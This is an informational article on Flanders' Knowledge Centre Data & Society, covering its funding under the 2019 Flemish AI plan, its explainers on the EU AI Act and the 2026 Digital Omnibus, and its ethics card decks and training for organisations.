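# The Knowledge Centre Data &amp; Society: Flanders' centre on AI law and ethics

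## Origins, funding and organisation

The Knowledge Centre Data & Society (Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij) is a publicly funded centre in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking northern region of Belgium. It works on the legal, ethical and social questions that artificial intelligence raises. Its Dutch abbreviation is KDM, and some English texts use KCDS. Research groups at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), Ghent University and KU Leuven run it together. The Centre dates from 2019, when the Flemish government adopted its first policy plan for AI.

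The Centre serves companies, policymakers, regulators and citizens. According to *Knowledge Centre for Data and Society* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of national AI policies, it aims to help all four get the greatest social or economic benefit from AI. To do so, it brings together the organisations that represent them and produces tools, advice and recommendations. It has no regulatory powers, so it cannot inspect or fine companies, and its advice is not binding.

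### The 2019 AI plan

The plan is Flemish because Belgium's regions make their own economic and innovation policy. In 2018 the department for economy, science and innovation (EWI) had the consultancy PwC compare Flanders with other countries. That July it presented the results to about 130 people from government, universities and business. The cabinet approved the plan on 22 March 2019.

The purpose was mainly economic. In the Vlaamse Regering's *Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie* (2019), the note on which the cabinet decided, the Flemish government wrote that it wanted to speed up the digitalisation of Flemish business and the adoption of AI in particular. It divided the money under three headings:

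- **Basic research, about €12 million a year.** The research centre imec coordinates a joint programme on four problems: decision-making from data, AI on small low-power devices, systems in which many independent actors interact, and AI that works smoothly with people.
- **Use in companies, €15 million a year.** VLAIO, the Flemish agency for innovation and entrepreneurship, spends this mostly through subsidies and advice schemes that it already ran.
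- **Supporting policy, about €5 million a year.** This pays for training, public outreach and work on ethics and law, and it is where the Centre sits.

The government had set aside €30 million for the plan, but the three amounts add up to €32 million. *Flemish Policy Plan AI* (2025), the OECD's entry on the plan, also gives €32 million.

In this economic plan, the government said many worries about AI were justified, but complained that debates about them tend to dwell on possible harms and overlook the opportunities. It therefore proposed dealing with ethical questions while a system is still being designed. It thought earlier discussion could prevent failures such as Amazon's recruitment tool, which produced discriminatory results.

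For this work the government announced a "Kenniscentrum Ethiek", a knowledge centre for ethics, with two tasks. The centre would follow international trends in the ethical handling of AI, in sectors from biotechnology to food, and it would give expert advice when policy questions came up in Flanders. The planned budget for supporting policy shows how large a part this was:

| Item in the 2019 plan | Amount |
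|---|---|
| Knowledge centre for ethics | €750,000 |
| Digital skills of students and doctoral candidates | €1,000,000 |
| Digital skills in secondary schools | €1,000,000 |
| Digital skills of people already in work | €1,000,000 |
| Science communication | €500,000 |
| Website, events, prizes and coordination | €415,000 |
| Online AI course for the general public | €150,000 |
| **Total** | **€4,815,000** |

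The centre's share was a little under a sixth of the budget for supporting policy and just over 2% of the whole plan's budget. The government set no target or indicators for the centre, although it set a target for the online course (basic knowledge of AI for 100,000 people within three years) and proposed indicators for research and for the reach among companies.

By the time the centre opened, "data and society" had replaced "ethics" in its name, and its remit had grown. The Departement EWI's *Plan van aanpak voor de in 2023 geplande evaluaties* (2022), a planning document for a later evaluation, lists the centre's tasks. It was to write policy advice for government, develop guidelines with companies, cover privacy and data protection, hold consultations, and run a yearly survey of how far citizens accept and trust AI.

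Two other initiatives developed alongside the Centre under supporting policy. The Flemish AI Academy (VAIA), in which all Flemish universities and university colleges take part, organises a doctoral school and continuing education in AI. The amai! programme, which the Centre started with the citizen-science organisation Scivil, involves citizens in the development of AI.

### What the Centre receives

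EWI funded the Centre until the end of 2024. On 1 January 2025, EWI merged with the department for work and social economy to form a new department, WEWIS. Departement WEWIS (2025) put the Centre's own share at €756,000 in its business plan for that year.

That is €6,000 more than the government had planned in 2019. Belgian consumer prices rose by more than a fifth over the same six years, so the Centre's basic grant buys less than originally planned. VAIA did better. When the government renewed the AI plan in 2024, it raised the academy's subsidy by 10%, or €100,000, partly to cover higher staff costs.

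The renewed plan runs from 2024 to 2028. It keeps the three headings and has a budget of more than €34 million a year, as Matthias Diependaele, the minister responsible, reported to the Flemish Parliament. His budget report, *Beleids- en Begrotingstoelichting Economie, Wetenschap en Innovatie*, lists €14.185 million a year for research and €1.1 million for VAIA. WEWIS itself manages about €2.35 million of the budget for supporting policy, and the Centre accounts for roughly a third of that.

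The Centre's funding agreement is a covenant with Departement WEWIS, and its term is separate from that of the AI plan. The department planned to evaluate the Centre in 2025 and to negotiate a new covenant that autumn.

The merger seems to have changed little for the Centre beyond the name of its funder. WEWIS answers to three ministers, one for economy and innovation, one for work and one for the social economy. The Centre stayed in the economy and innovation portfolio under Diependaele, who also heads the Flemish government. Officials seem unsure how to classify the Centre. In one overview in the business plan, they list it among thirteen specialised knowledge institutions, alongside a botanic garden and a marine institute. In another, they list it as a support centre for policy research, and the work programme for AI ethics and training comes under science communication.

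### Three research groups and one steering group

One principle of the 2019 plan was to create no new legal entities. The Centre is therefore a partnership between existing research groups, each of which remains part of its university.

- **imec-SMIT** at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel studies media, innovation and technology, and how people and organisations take them up.
- **imec-MICT** at Ghent University works in the same broad field of media, technology and society, with much attention to users.
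- **CiTiP**, the Centre for IT & IP Law at KU Leuven, supplies the legal expertise, from data protection to the regulation of AI.

The prefix "imec" refers to a large research centre for nanoelectronics and digital technology, headquartered in Leuven. Imec is one of four "strategic research centres" that the Flemish government funds to connect basic research with industrial use. Its Flemish funding in 2025 was €157.4 million, about two hundred times the Centre's. It has affiliated groups at the universities, including SMIT and MICT. Through them, the Centre is linked to imec, which coordinates the research part of the AI plan, although the Centre's own task is social and legal.

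Rob Heyman coordinated the Centre in earlier years. As of December 2026 the coordinator is Pieter Duysburgh.

The Centre has its own steering group, which sits above the coordinator and includes representatives of the organisations with a stake in the Centre's work. VAIA also has its own steering group. EWI and VLAIO set up another, with members from business and research, to oversee the AI plan as a whole. It meets four times a year.

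### The 2023 evaluation of the AI plan

The 2019 plan did not provide for an outside evaluation. In 2021 the officials in charge of the plan asked for one, and the consultancy Technopolis carried it out in 2023. The evaluation's design largely determined what it could find out about the Centre. Departement EWI made the research programme the starting point, because research had advanced furthest. It asked for a self-evaluation by the programme's coordinators, along with an external consultant and panels of experts. For supporting policy, the department wanted to know how the initiatives were connected to the plan and what they had contributed to it, rather than have each one assessed separately.

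Van der Graaf, Scholten and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in the summary of *De evaluatie van het Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie* that they looked mainly at research and covered the other two headings less fully. Their judgement of supporting policy was favourable but limited. They found that the Centre, VAIA and amai! had all made progress towards their goals, and interviewees spoke well of all three. It was unclear whether citizens had become more aware of AI as a result, or professionals more knowledgeable, and the evaluators placed that question outside their scope.

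The evaluation offers evidence that the Centre had a good reputation among those who dealt with it, but it did not measure the Centre's effects. The reported "progress" is also less meaningful because, as van der Graaf and colleagues remarked, the goals of the whole plan were so broad that they were fairly easy to reach, and "giving an impulse" to something can hardly be checked. They advised the department to set specific, measurable objectives with target values for each of the three headings.

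They found the governance heavy because largely the same parties sat on the general steering group and on those of the Centre and VAIA. They also found little contact between the plan's supporting policy and its other parts. The strongest link was VAIA's doctoral school, which shared people with the research programme, while contact with the company schemes appeared limited.

The lack of contact is the more serious problem for the Centre. The government had wanted ethical questions raised during design, and the designers were the researchers and companies it funded under the other two headings. The Centre did work with researchers where needed, but the evaluators found that the three parts did not cooperate systematically. They recommended closer cooperation and a single front desk to direct companies, public bodies and citizens to the right organisation.

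### Basic terms of the AI Act

Much of the Centre's work now concerns the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. The Act applies directly in all member states, and its duties take effect in stages. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of 2026, softened some of these duties and postponed others.

The Act regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use. Most explanations distinguish four levels:

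- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans a short list of practices outright. Examples are social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, and systems that infer the emotions of employees or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons.
- **High risk.** These systems may come on the market, but under strict conditions. Some are safety components of products that already need an outside safety check, such as medical devices. Others serve a purpose on a list in the Act, which covers areas such as education, recruitment, access to essential services and policing.
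- **Transparency risk.** People must be able to know what they are dealing with. A chatbot has to make clear that it is a machine, and whoever publishes a deepfake has to disclose that it is artificial.
- **Minimal risk.** Everything else, a spam filter for instance, carries no specific duties under this scheme.

The levels, usually drawn as a pyramid, can overlap. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers is a high-risk system and must also meet the transparency rules. Separate rules apply to companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind many chatbots.

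An organisation's obligations also depend on its role. A **provider** develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, for money or free of charge. A **deployer** (in Dutch *gebruiksverantwoordelijke*) uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. Someone who uses a chatbot at home to plan a holiday is neither a provider nor a deployer.

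When a temporary employment agency buys software to rank CVs, the software company is the provider and the agency is the deployer. Because this is a high-risk use, the provider has to manage risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation and show that the system conforms to the Act before selling it. The agency has lighter duties. It has to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system and tell applicants that it is using one. If the agency puts its own brand on the software or modifies it substantially, it legally becomes a provider and takes on the heavier duties.

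## Explaining EU AI law

The AI Act originally had 113 articles and 13 annexes, and in July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI amended more than thirty of those articles. Most companies have nobody whose job is to read such texts, so the Centre picks out the rules that matter to organisations and explains them in a few pages of everyday language.

A single example makes it easier to see how rules can lose detail when they are explained. Suppose a Flemish manufacturer with 400 employees buys software that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and uses it unmodified under the supplier's name. Like the temporary employment agency in the earlier example, the manufacturer is therefore the deployer of a high-risk system. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, and De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, gives it as the first example.

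### brAInfood and the life-cycle sheet

The Centre's usual format is brAInfood, a series of short illustrated explainers, each on one question. The early ones covered vocabulary rather than law. *How to survive a conversation about AI?* (2020) is a glossary with everyday examples, such as the "cobots" that work beside people in factories. In a later quiz, the Centre (2021) asked whether it is a problem when users do not understand how an AI system reaches its decisions, and offered "humans are black boxes too" as one possible answer. The Centre also made an edition for teachers, *AI in onderwijs* (AI in education), with imec-MICT and Digisprong, the Flemish knowledge centre for digital education.

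The Centre's *How is the AI lifecycle regulated?* (2024) applies the format to law. It came out in January 2024, some months before the EU formally adopted the AI Act, and its main point is that the Act is only one of many laws that developers have to follow. The sheet is a grid of three phases against four bodies of law. In shortened form it looks like this:

| | Design | Development | Implementation |
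|---|---|---|---|
| **Contract law** | Licences for data, models and computing power | Agreements on ownership, use and confidentiality | Terms and conditions for users |
| **AI Act** | Risk category; quality of the data | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | Conformity assessment, registration, corrective action |
| **Data protection** | Lawful basis, purpose limitation, data minimisation | Impact assessment; protection by design and by default | Transparency, people's rights, limits on automated decisions |
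| **Other** | Copyright, access to data, professional secrecy | Technical standards, patents | Consumer law, copyright in the output, content moderation, liability |

In the cell for data protection during development, the Centre describes three steps a developer can take. An impact assessment helps find risks while there is still time to build in safeguards. Protection "by design" means using technical measures to limit the data, such as pseudonyms or automatic deletion of what the system no longer needs. The maker of a CV tool could follow this advice by replacing names with codes and deleting old applications after a fixed period. Protection "by default" means the system starts with its most protective settings, though users may choose to share more in return for extra functions.

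The grid ties each rule to the point when a developer can still easily act on it. This is close to the Flemish government's 2019 proposal to deal with ethical questions during design.

The sheet is less useful to the manufacturer, which does not develop AI. Its two language versions also differ on who must enable people to exercise their rights over their data once the system is in use. The English version names the deployer, while *Hoe is de AI-levenscyclus gereguleerd?* (2024), the Dutch version, names the developer. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, the duty falls on whoever decides why and how to process the data, which for job applications is normally the employer. A Flemish HR manager who read only the Dutch sheet could wrongly leave this duty to the supplier.

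The grid also omits employment and equality law, although equality law determines whether a ranking that disadvantages women or older applicants is unlawful. The Centre does warn readers that the sheet is not exhaustive.

### The timeline after the Digital Omnibus

By 2026 many organisations mainly needed to know when each rule would start to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

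The Centre reacted quickly. The English version of its *AI Act timeline* carries the date July 2026, and the Dutch web page that explains the changes, *Tijdlijn AI Act*, dates from 26 August. The timeline runs from February 2025 to December 2030 and marks each entry with a coloured bar:

- White means that the Omnibus has not changed the obligation.
- Red marks an old deadline that no longer applies.
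- Green marks a new deadline or a new obligation.

The red bars let readers who had planned for the old dates see what has moved, and can be skipped by anyone who wants only the current rules.

The biggest change is the delay for high-risk systems. For uses on the Annex III list, including recruitment, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as toys and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

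Systems already on the market before those dates stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. The Centre mentions this on the timeline but leaves out a detail from the recitals, the explanatory part at the beginning of the regulation. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model came onto the market. If the supplier first sold its CV tool in 2026 and the manufacturer bought the same tool in 2029, neither company would have high-risk duties as long as the design had not changed significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if the design does not change.

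On 2 December 2026, a ban took effect on AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A provider breaks the ban if it intends the system for this purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against it. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make such material. The Centre's timeline describes the ban as if it covered every system that produces such material, but the Centre's web page explains the conditions for providers, such as companies that offer image generators.

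The Omnibus also makes it easier to use sensitive data to look for bias. The GDPR gives special protection to data on matters such as ethnic origin, health and religion. That creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to check whether a system discriminates, because the check may require exactly those data. The original Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends it to deployers and to other AI systems and models, under strict conditions:

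- Synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough for the check.
- The organisation secures the data and shares them with nobody else.
- It deletes them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- It records why it needed them.

The manufacturer could therefore test whether the tool ranks applicants of a certain origin lower. It can already do so because the article took effect with the Omnibus, but this part of the article does not require anyone to.

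According to the Centre's summary, machines with AI have to meet only the safety rules for their own sector and no longer the high-risk requirements of the AI Act. That is correct, but manufacturers may overestimate the relief, because they will face much the same requirements under the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has to write the relevant requirements of the Act into that regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

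The last large group of changes helps small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise but have fewer than 750 employees. These companies get lighter versions of existing obligations, although the Centre calls this a wider "exemption" (*vrijstelling*). They may use a simplified form for technical documentation, for instance, and their fines have a lower ceiling for most infringements. With 400 employees, the manufacturer probably belongs to this group. It would benefit mainly from the lower ceiling, because the provider is responsible for the documentation.

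UNIZO, the Flemish organisation for small businesses and the self-employed, offers the timeline on its own website. This suggests the timeline reaches companies beyond the Centre's audience, but does not show how many of them act on it.

### The AI literacy guide

Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, matters to almost every organisation that works with AI, because it does not depend on the level of risk. The Centre's guide *De verplichting van de AI Act m.b.t. AI-geletterdheid in 4 vragen*, dated 29 August 2026, explains what the duty means, how to meet it, who supervises it and what sanctions follow.

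The Centre prints the old and new versions of the AI literacy article one after the other. Under the old version, which applied from 2 February 2025, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among the people who work with AI on their behalf. Since 27 July 2026, they have had to take measures to support the development of that literacy, but do not have to guarantee a specific level for any individual. Under both versions, organisations must consider what their staff already know, where the system will be used and whom it will affect.

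The change is smaller than the Centre suggests on its timeline page, which describes the old duty as one to guarantee sufficient literacy. The old article required organisations to ensure this only as far as possible. The new one removes the benchmark of sufficient literacy, so an inspector would now check whether the manufacturer has made a reasonable effort to help its recruiters learn, rather than whether they know enough to use the tool.

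The Centre says there is no single way to meet the duty in Article 4. It describes the duty as an *inspanningsverbintenis*, a Belgian legal term for an obligation to make an effort rather than achieve a result, and says the article does not require employers to test their staff systematically. The Commission has to publish practical examples, and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, has to adopt recommendations. The manufacturer could reasonably start by teaching its recruiters what the ranking is based on and when to distrust it.

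National market surveillance authorities began supervising the duty in early August 2026, according to the law firm Covington, which cited the Commission's questions and answers. Under an exception added by the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office usually supervises a company that has built both a general-purpose model and the system that runs on it. If the CV tool were such a system, the AI Office would supervise the supplier, while the Belgian authority would remain responsible for the manufacturer.

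Cabral (2025) pointed out that the original Act lists no fine for breaching Article 4. Authorities could take other measures, but they could not impose a fine on the basis of the Act alone. The Omnibus does not add Article 4 to the list, but it requires national penalties to cover any infringement of the Act and allows them to include administrative fines. It also allows the AI Office to fine companies it supervises for breaking any applicable provision, even one not on the list.

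The manufacturer can therefore be fined if Belgian law provides for it. The Centre writes that the emphasis is on support rather than sanctions. This fairly describes what the legislator intended, but a breach could still cost a company money.

Opinions differ on whether the softer duty is wise. The European Union justified the change by arguing that a strict duty burdened companies, especially small ones, and did not suit every type of organisation. But in *AI literacy is not a luxury*, Goodger, a policy analyst at the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, argued that the push for simplification makes binding requirements more necessary. The Knowledge Centre does not take sides in its guide, but it stresses in a note marked "Important" that AI literacy is still an obligation.

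### When the duty of human oversight begins

One sentence in the guide could mislead the manufacturer. After explaining the softer Article 4, the Centre writes that deployers of high-risk systems still have the full duty, under Article 26(2), to entrust human oversight to competent people. The European Commission's web page *Article 26* says these people need "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support.

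The Centre is right that the Omnibus left this duty unchanged. The wording is the same in the consolidated Act of 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces. But the duty does not apply to the manufacturer yet. Article 26 is in Section 3 of Chapter III, and under the amending regulation that section applies to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. If the tool was on the market before then, the duty starts only after a significant change to its design. The Centre's timeline has the right date, but someone who reads only the guide may well conclude that the duty already applies.

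The manufacturer's position in December 2026 is as follows:

| Rule | Applies | What it means for the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Now | It needs a lawful ground, has to inform applicants and may not normally let software alone reject them |
| Article 4, AI literacy | Now, in its softer form | It has to help its recruiters learn to use the tool |
| Article 5, banned practices | Now | It may not use functions that infer emotions in the workplace |
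| Article 4a, bias detection | Now | It may use sensitive data to test for bias, under strict conditions |
| Article 26, duties of deployers | From 2 December 2027, or after a significant design change if the tool was on the market earlier | It has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversight, monitor the tool, keep its logs and inform employees and applicants |

During the delay until 2027, someone at the manufacturer must still review applications properly, even though the AI Act does not yet specify what training that person needs. The GDPR already restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone, and its recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

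### Where general guidance stops

The Centre can explain a category, but it cannot decide whether a particular product belongs in it without examining the product. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. Software that copies dates and diplomas from CVs into a database might qualify. Software that ranks applicants by predicted performance does not, because a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. Many products do some of both, and the customer may not be able to tell from the supplier's brochure which function it is buying. The manufacturer would need a legal adviser to examine the tool and the contract. An employer that misclassified a tool after relying on a free guide would still be responsible for the mistake.

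The life-cycle sheet's section on liability is now out of date. It told developers about the AI Liability Directive, which the Centre correctly described as a proposal. The directive would have helped people who claim damages for harm involving an AI system, by giving them access to evidence and letting courts presume certain facts in their favour. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it saw no prospect of agreement on the text, and it withdrew the proposal later that year. Claimants now have to rely on national liability law and the EU's rules for defective products. The EU has also changed those rules through a new Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software as a product and covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026.

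The Centre can correct its own website, but it has less control over copies elsewhere. CLAIRE, a European network of AI researchers, still hosts the 2024 sheet in both languages, including the paragraph on the withdrawn directive. The sheet's licence allows anyone to publish a corrected version. The Centre gave the 2026 timeline a stricter licence, which forbids others to distribute altered versions. This prevents other organisations from introducing errors into the dates, but only the Centre can publish an update when the dates change again.

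## Ethics tools, training and advice for organisations

Many uses of AI at work carry no specific duties under the AI Act but can still go wrong. If a sales employee sends out a quotation with a delivery date that a chatbot invented, the company may not have broken the Act, but it has misled its customer. The Centre offers discussion tools, courses and individual advice for such problems. It calls part of this work "ethics in practice". According to the imec-SMIT, VUB staff profile *Willemien Laenens*, this means making ethical reflection a practical part of designing, introducing, using and evaluating AI.

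The Centre's ethics tools lead to a conversation from which an organisation has to draw its own conclusions, while the legal tools lead to an answer. With the Centre's *AI Act transparantievereisten*, for example, an organisation that runs a chatbot or makes texts and images with AI can work out its transparency duties in three steps.

### The GenAI Blind Spots cards

GenAI Blind Spots is a set of cards for teams that work with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. The blind spots are risks that people easily overlook because the technology is so quick and convenient. As VUB describes the set, each card belongs to one of four domains:

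- how developers build an AI application
- how people in the organisation use it
- what can follow from its output
- how it affects the organisation and society more widely.

The invented delivery date would fall under the third. Other themes in the set include data quality and the reliability of AI-generated information.

Each card opens with a central question, followed by a short explanation and a concrete example so that people without a technical background can join in. Reflection questions then relate the discussion to the team's own work.

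The Centre based the cards on workshops with experts, input from professionals who work on AI training programmes, and the scientific literature on the ethics of generative AI. In its account, VUB does not mention a trial of the finished cards with working teams. Anyone can download the set for free in Dutch or English, and the VUB webshop sells a printed copy for €10.

A team can run a session by following the layout of a card:

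1. It picks a card that fits something it already does with AI or plans to do.
2. Someone reads out the central question and the explanation.
3. The team compares the example with its own practice.
4. It discusses the reflection questions and writes down what it wants to change.

### Working through one theme: shadow use

One theme in the set is "shadow use", employees' use of AI tools outside their organisation's view or policies. Figures from the Netherlands suggest this is common. Dutch IT Channel's *20 procent werknemers koopt zelf AI-tools* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,000 working people by Aces Direct, an IT supplier. One in five had paid for a private AI subscription to use for work, and 35% said their organisation had not explained enough about using AI.

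The 20% is only a rough guide to shadow use. It excludes people with free accounts and may include some whose employer knows about the subscription and does not mind. The survey also comes from a company that sells IT to employers. But Nieuws.nl's *ESB* (2026), a news agency report, also describes Dutch employees as often further ahead with AI than their employers.

Consider again the Flemish manufacturer with 400 employees that bought a tool to rank applicants. Suppose the tool gives only a ranking, and some recruiters also paste CVs into their private chatbot accounts to get summaries. The CVs contain personal data, and the manufacturer has no agreement with the chatbot company about what happens to that data. It also cannot check whether the summaries are right, because it does not know they exist.

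In a session on shadow use, the recruitment team could discuss questions such as these:

- Which AI tools do we use that the company has not approved, and for what?
- What do these tools offer that the official ones lack?
- Which information should never go into a private account?
- Whom can we ask for a new tool, and how long does an answer take?

The right remedy depends on the answers. Recruiters who did not know that CVs were a problem need an explanation, while those who knew but had eighty applications to read by Friday need an approved tool that writes summaries. If the manufacturer only banned private accounts, the second group might keep using them and hide it better.

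The session works only if people are honest about something their employer may regard as misconduct. A manager could promise beforehand that nobody will be punished for what they report, or collect the answers anonymously.

### The 2019 AI Blindspot deck

*AI Blindspot*, a similar set of cards, appeared several years earlier in the United States. It defines blind spots as oversights in a team's workflow that can have harmful unintended consequences. Calderon, Taber and colleagues developed the cards in 2019 during Assembly, a programme of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab.

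The deck has nine cards in three stages. The planning cards cover the system's purpose, whether the data are representative, privacy and possible abuse. The building cards cover discrimination by proxy, explainability and the chosen measure of success. The deployment cards cover changing conditions that make a system less accurate, and people's right to contest a decision. There is also a blank "joker" card for problems the designers did not foresee.

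One card in the deck, for example, covers discrimination by proxy. An algorithm can disadvantage a group even if nobody gives it data on who belongs to that group, because other data may reveal it. The card's example is Amazon's recruitment tool, which the Flemish government also cited in its 2019 plan. Past hiring had favoured men, and the system learned to mark down CVs with phrases such as "women's" teams. The card recommends examining past practice in the field, removing features that correlate with vulnerable groups, and developing a numerical test of fairness. It also lists people to consult, including statisticians and human rights advocates.

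Much of this advice is for developers. The manufacturer cannot remove features from software that it bought, although it can ask the supplier about them and test the results. The Centre's set gives more room to organisations in that position:

| | AI Blindspot (2019) | GenAI Blind Spots |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | AI systems in general | Generative AI at work |
| **Arrangement** | Planning, building, deploying | Development, use, consequences of output, broader impact |
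| **On each card** | Summary, recommended actions, real case, people to consult, link to further material | Central question, explanation, example, reflection questions |
| **Main users** | Teams that plan, build or deploy a system | Teams in organisations that work with generative AI |

The 2019 cards give more direction, because they include actions and people to contact. A team using the Centre's cards has to work out more of this itself.

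The Centre probably knew the American deck, but it is not certain that its own cards are based on it. The names are nearly identical, and both sets combine a short explanation with an example. The method is also used in Brussels, where FARI's *AI Blindspots*, a 90-minute workshop for non-technical professionals, goes through the stages of an AI project and is "grounded in MIT research". However, VUB does not mention the 2019 deck among the Centre's sources, and cards are a familiar format in technology ethics. *The Moral-IT Deck* (Urquhart and Craigon, 2021), for example, presents another set as a tool for "ethics by design".

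The licence of the 2019 deck lets anyone, including the Centre, adapt the cards if they credit the makers. The similarities make some influence likely, but they do not show that the Centre adapted the cards.

### Collecting ideas from staff

The Centre pairs its cards with a tool called "Wat is jouw idee voor AI?" ("What is your idea for AI?"). It presented both on 20 October 2026 at the Flanders AI Forum in Mechelen, in a session on involving employees and users when a company introduces AI. According to the Centre's *Terugblik Flanders AI Forum 2026*, the cards and the tool help companies identify ideas for AI and the blind spots that come with them. The session also covered ways to involve customers and other outside users.

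The combination makes sense because employees often know best which tasks take too long and where mistakes occur. If the manufacturer had asked its recruiters for ideas before buying the CV tool, they might have said they needed summaries more than a ranking. The manufacturer could then have used the cards to examine the risks of that idea before anyone opened a private account.

Asking employees for ideas on how to use AI also leads them to expect action. Those who hear nothing more may be less willing to take part next time. Employees may also hold back if they suspect the company will use their ideas to cut jobs, so it helps to say at the start what will happen with the results.

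### The three-day course

For people who need more than a single session, the Centre scheduled a three-day course in Dutch for November 2026, *Verantwoorde AI in de praktijk* ("Responsible AI in practice"). Participants follow one practical case through the life cycle of an AI project. At each phase they weigh the ethical and legal questions and learn to apply tools, frameworks and step-by-step plans. The course takes a similar approach to the Centre's life-cycle sheet, but participants practise making the decisions.

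The Centre is also involved in an English-language course with almost the same name at PUC, which provides continuing education at KU Leuven. The Centre's *Twee opleidingen over verantwoorde AI in de praktijk in het najaar* (2026) compares the two courses. Both are for professionals who share responsibility for how AI is used in their own organisation or a client's. People from academic institutions teach both, but without an academic tone. The PUC course is broader and deals with responsible AI across an organisation. It combines self-paced online modules with four shorter meetings, some online and some in person.

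The Centre's course better suits someone with a particular project to manage. It takes three full days in a classroom, which a small company may find hard to spare. The PUC course is easier to fit around a job, but participants need the discipline to study alone.

### AI literacy by role

Far more employees use AI than will attend a three-day course. The Centre's *brAInfood* on AI literacy, dated 15 September 2026, cites the AI Barometer's finding that 58.8% of Flemish companies used AI in 2025. Many still lack knowledge and struggle with questions about safe, practical and lawful use.

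In the explainer, subtitled "from obligation to strategic advantage", the Centre tries to persuade companies that training staff in AI literacy is in their own interest as well as a legal duty, which it explains elsewhere. It uses three perspectives on literacy to work out which competences matter and gives an example of how a company can put them into practice. A longer vision paper sets out the same perspectives and discusses common misconceptions.

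Another of the Centre's 2026 publications describes AI literacy as knowledge, skills and attitudes. Attitudes are a useful addition, because a recruiter who knows that a ranking can be wrong may still accept it every time if checking takes effort and nobody asks about it.

At the Flanders AI Forum, the Centre and VAIA, the Flemish AI academy, discussed how a company can organise the training. They covered the different AI profiles among staff, which employees have a key role, and why one approach rarely works for everyone. People with different jobs, responsibilities and AI applications need different knowledge, and therefore different training.

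Recruiters at the manufacturer would have to learn when to distrust the ranking. The person who buys the software needs to know what to ask the supplier about its data and tests, but can leave daily use of the tool to others. An engineer who uses a chatbot to summarise technical manuals doesn't need any of this, but has to check the summary against the manual. A general introduction to AI would cover part of what each of them needs, but could leave out what matters most in their job.

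The Centre has also published a guide to measuring AI literacy within an organisation. The AI Act does not require employers to test their staff, but measuring literacy before and after a course would show whether staff had learned anything, though it would be weaker evidence of whether they work differently afterwards.

### The helpdesk and the tailored service

Some questions are too specific for cards or a course. For these the Centre opened a virtual helpdesk, which VUB announced while Rob Heyman was coordinator. Professionals who worked with AI, or wanted to, could ask about its legal and ethical sides. Heyman gave several examples:

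- How do we make an AI application comply with the GDPR?
- How do we make sure that it does not discriminate?
- What is a good balance between automation and human decisions?
- How do we make a diagnosis by a medical AI application transparent?

The advice came without obligation. If the Centre could not answer a question immediately, it would see whether it could set up a study on the subject. Organisations could therefore influence what the Centre worked on, and the researchers learned of problems they might not have thought of. Giving advice was also a practical way to reach designers and users of AI, with whom the Centre had little systematic contact through the rest of the Flemish plan.

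It is unclear whether the helpdesk still operates under that name. In December 2026 the main menu of the Centre's website had entries for contact and cooperation, but none for a helpdesk.

The Centre's tailored service, "Op maat", also seems to have changed. It was in the main menu in early October 2026 but had gone by the end of that month, when the Centre published *Geef je AI-principes een ruggengraat*. The Centre may have ended the service or moved it to the page on cooperation, so an organisation that wants individual help would do best to ask the Centre.

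### Whether discussion changes decisions

The Centre's and VUB's announcements of these tools do not report how many organisations use them or what those organisations changed as a result. *Responsible & Inclusive Cards* (Elsayed-Ali, Berger and colleagues, 2023), a study of a comparable online card tool for people in the technology industry, gives some indication of what to expect. The cards prompted discussion of difficult subjects, and participants took turns more equally and identified specific areas of their work to improve.

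More equal turns are valuable in a company because the junior employee who uses a system every day may know more about its faults than the manager who bought it. Identifying an improvement is still easier than carrying it out, especially when it costs money or delays a project. The findings support using cards to start a discussion, but do not establish that the cards lead to better products or decisions.

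Most work on ethical reflection has concentrated on people who design AI, but *Empowering Civil Servants*, a case study in a Dutch government organisation, looked at people who use it. The researchers used both guided experiments with generative AI and a serious game, which is a game with an educational purpose. The focus on users is closer to the situation of most Flemish companies, which buy their AI. Based on this study, a card session could also have employees try out a tool on harmless material and discuss the mistakes they see.

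The obvious objection to all such tools is that nobody has to act on the discussion. A team can discuss discrimination, agree that it is serious, and continue as before. The company can then cite the session as proof that it takes ethics seriously. The people most affected, such as rejected applicants, are usually absent, and those present may have no power to change the contract with the supplier.

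The American designers recognised part of this problem. The later version of the deck on the MIT Media Lab website has a fourth stage, monitoring, with new cards on consultation and oversight. The oversight card describes ethical principles and policies as "futile unless monitored and enforced", and recommends a diverse oversight body with formal authority.

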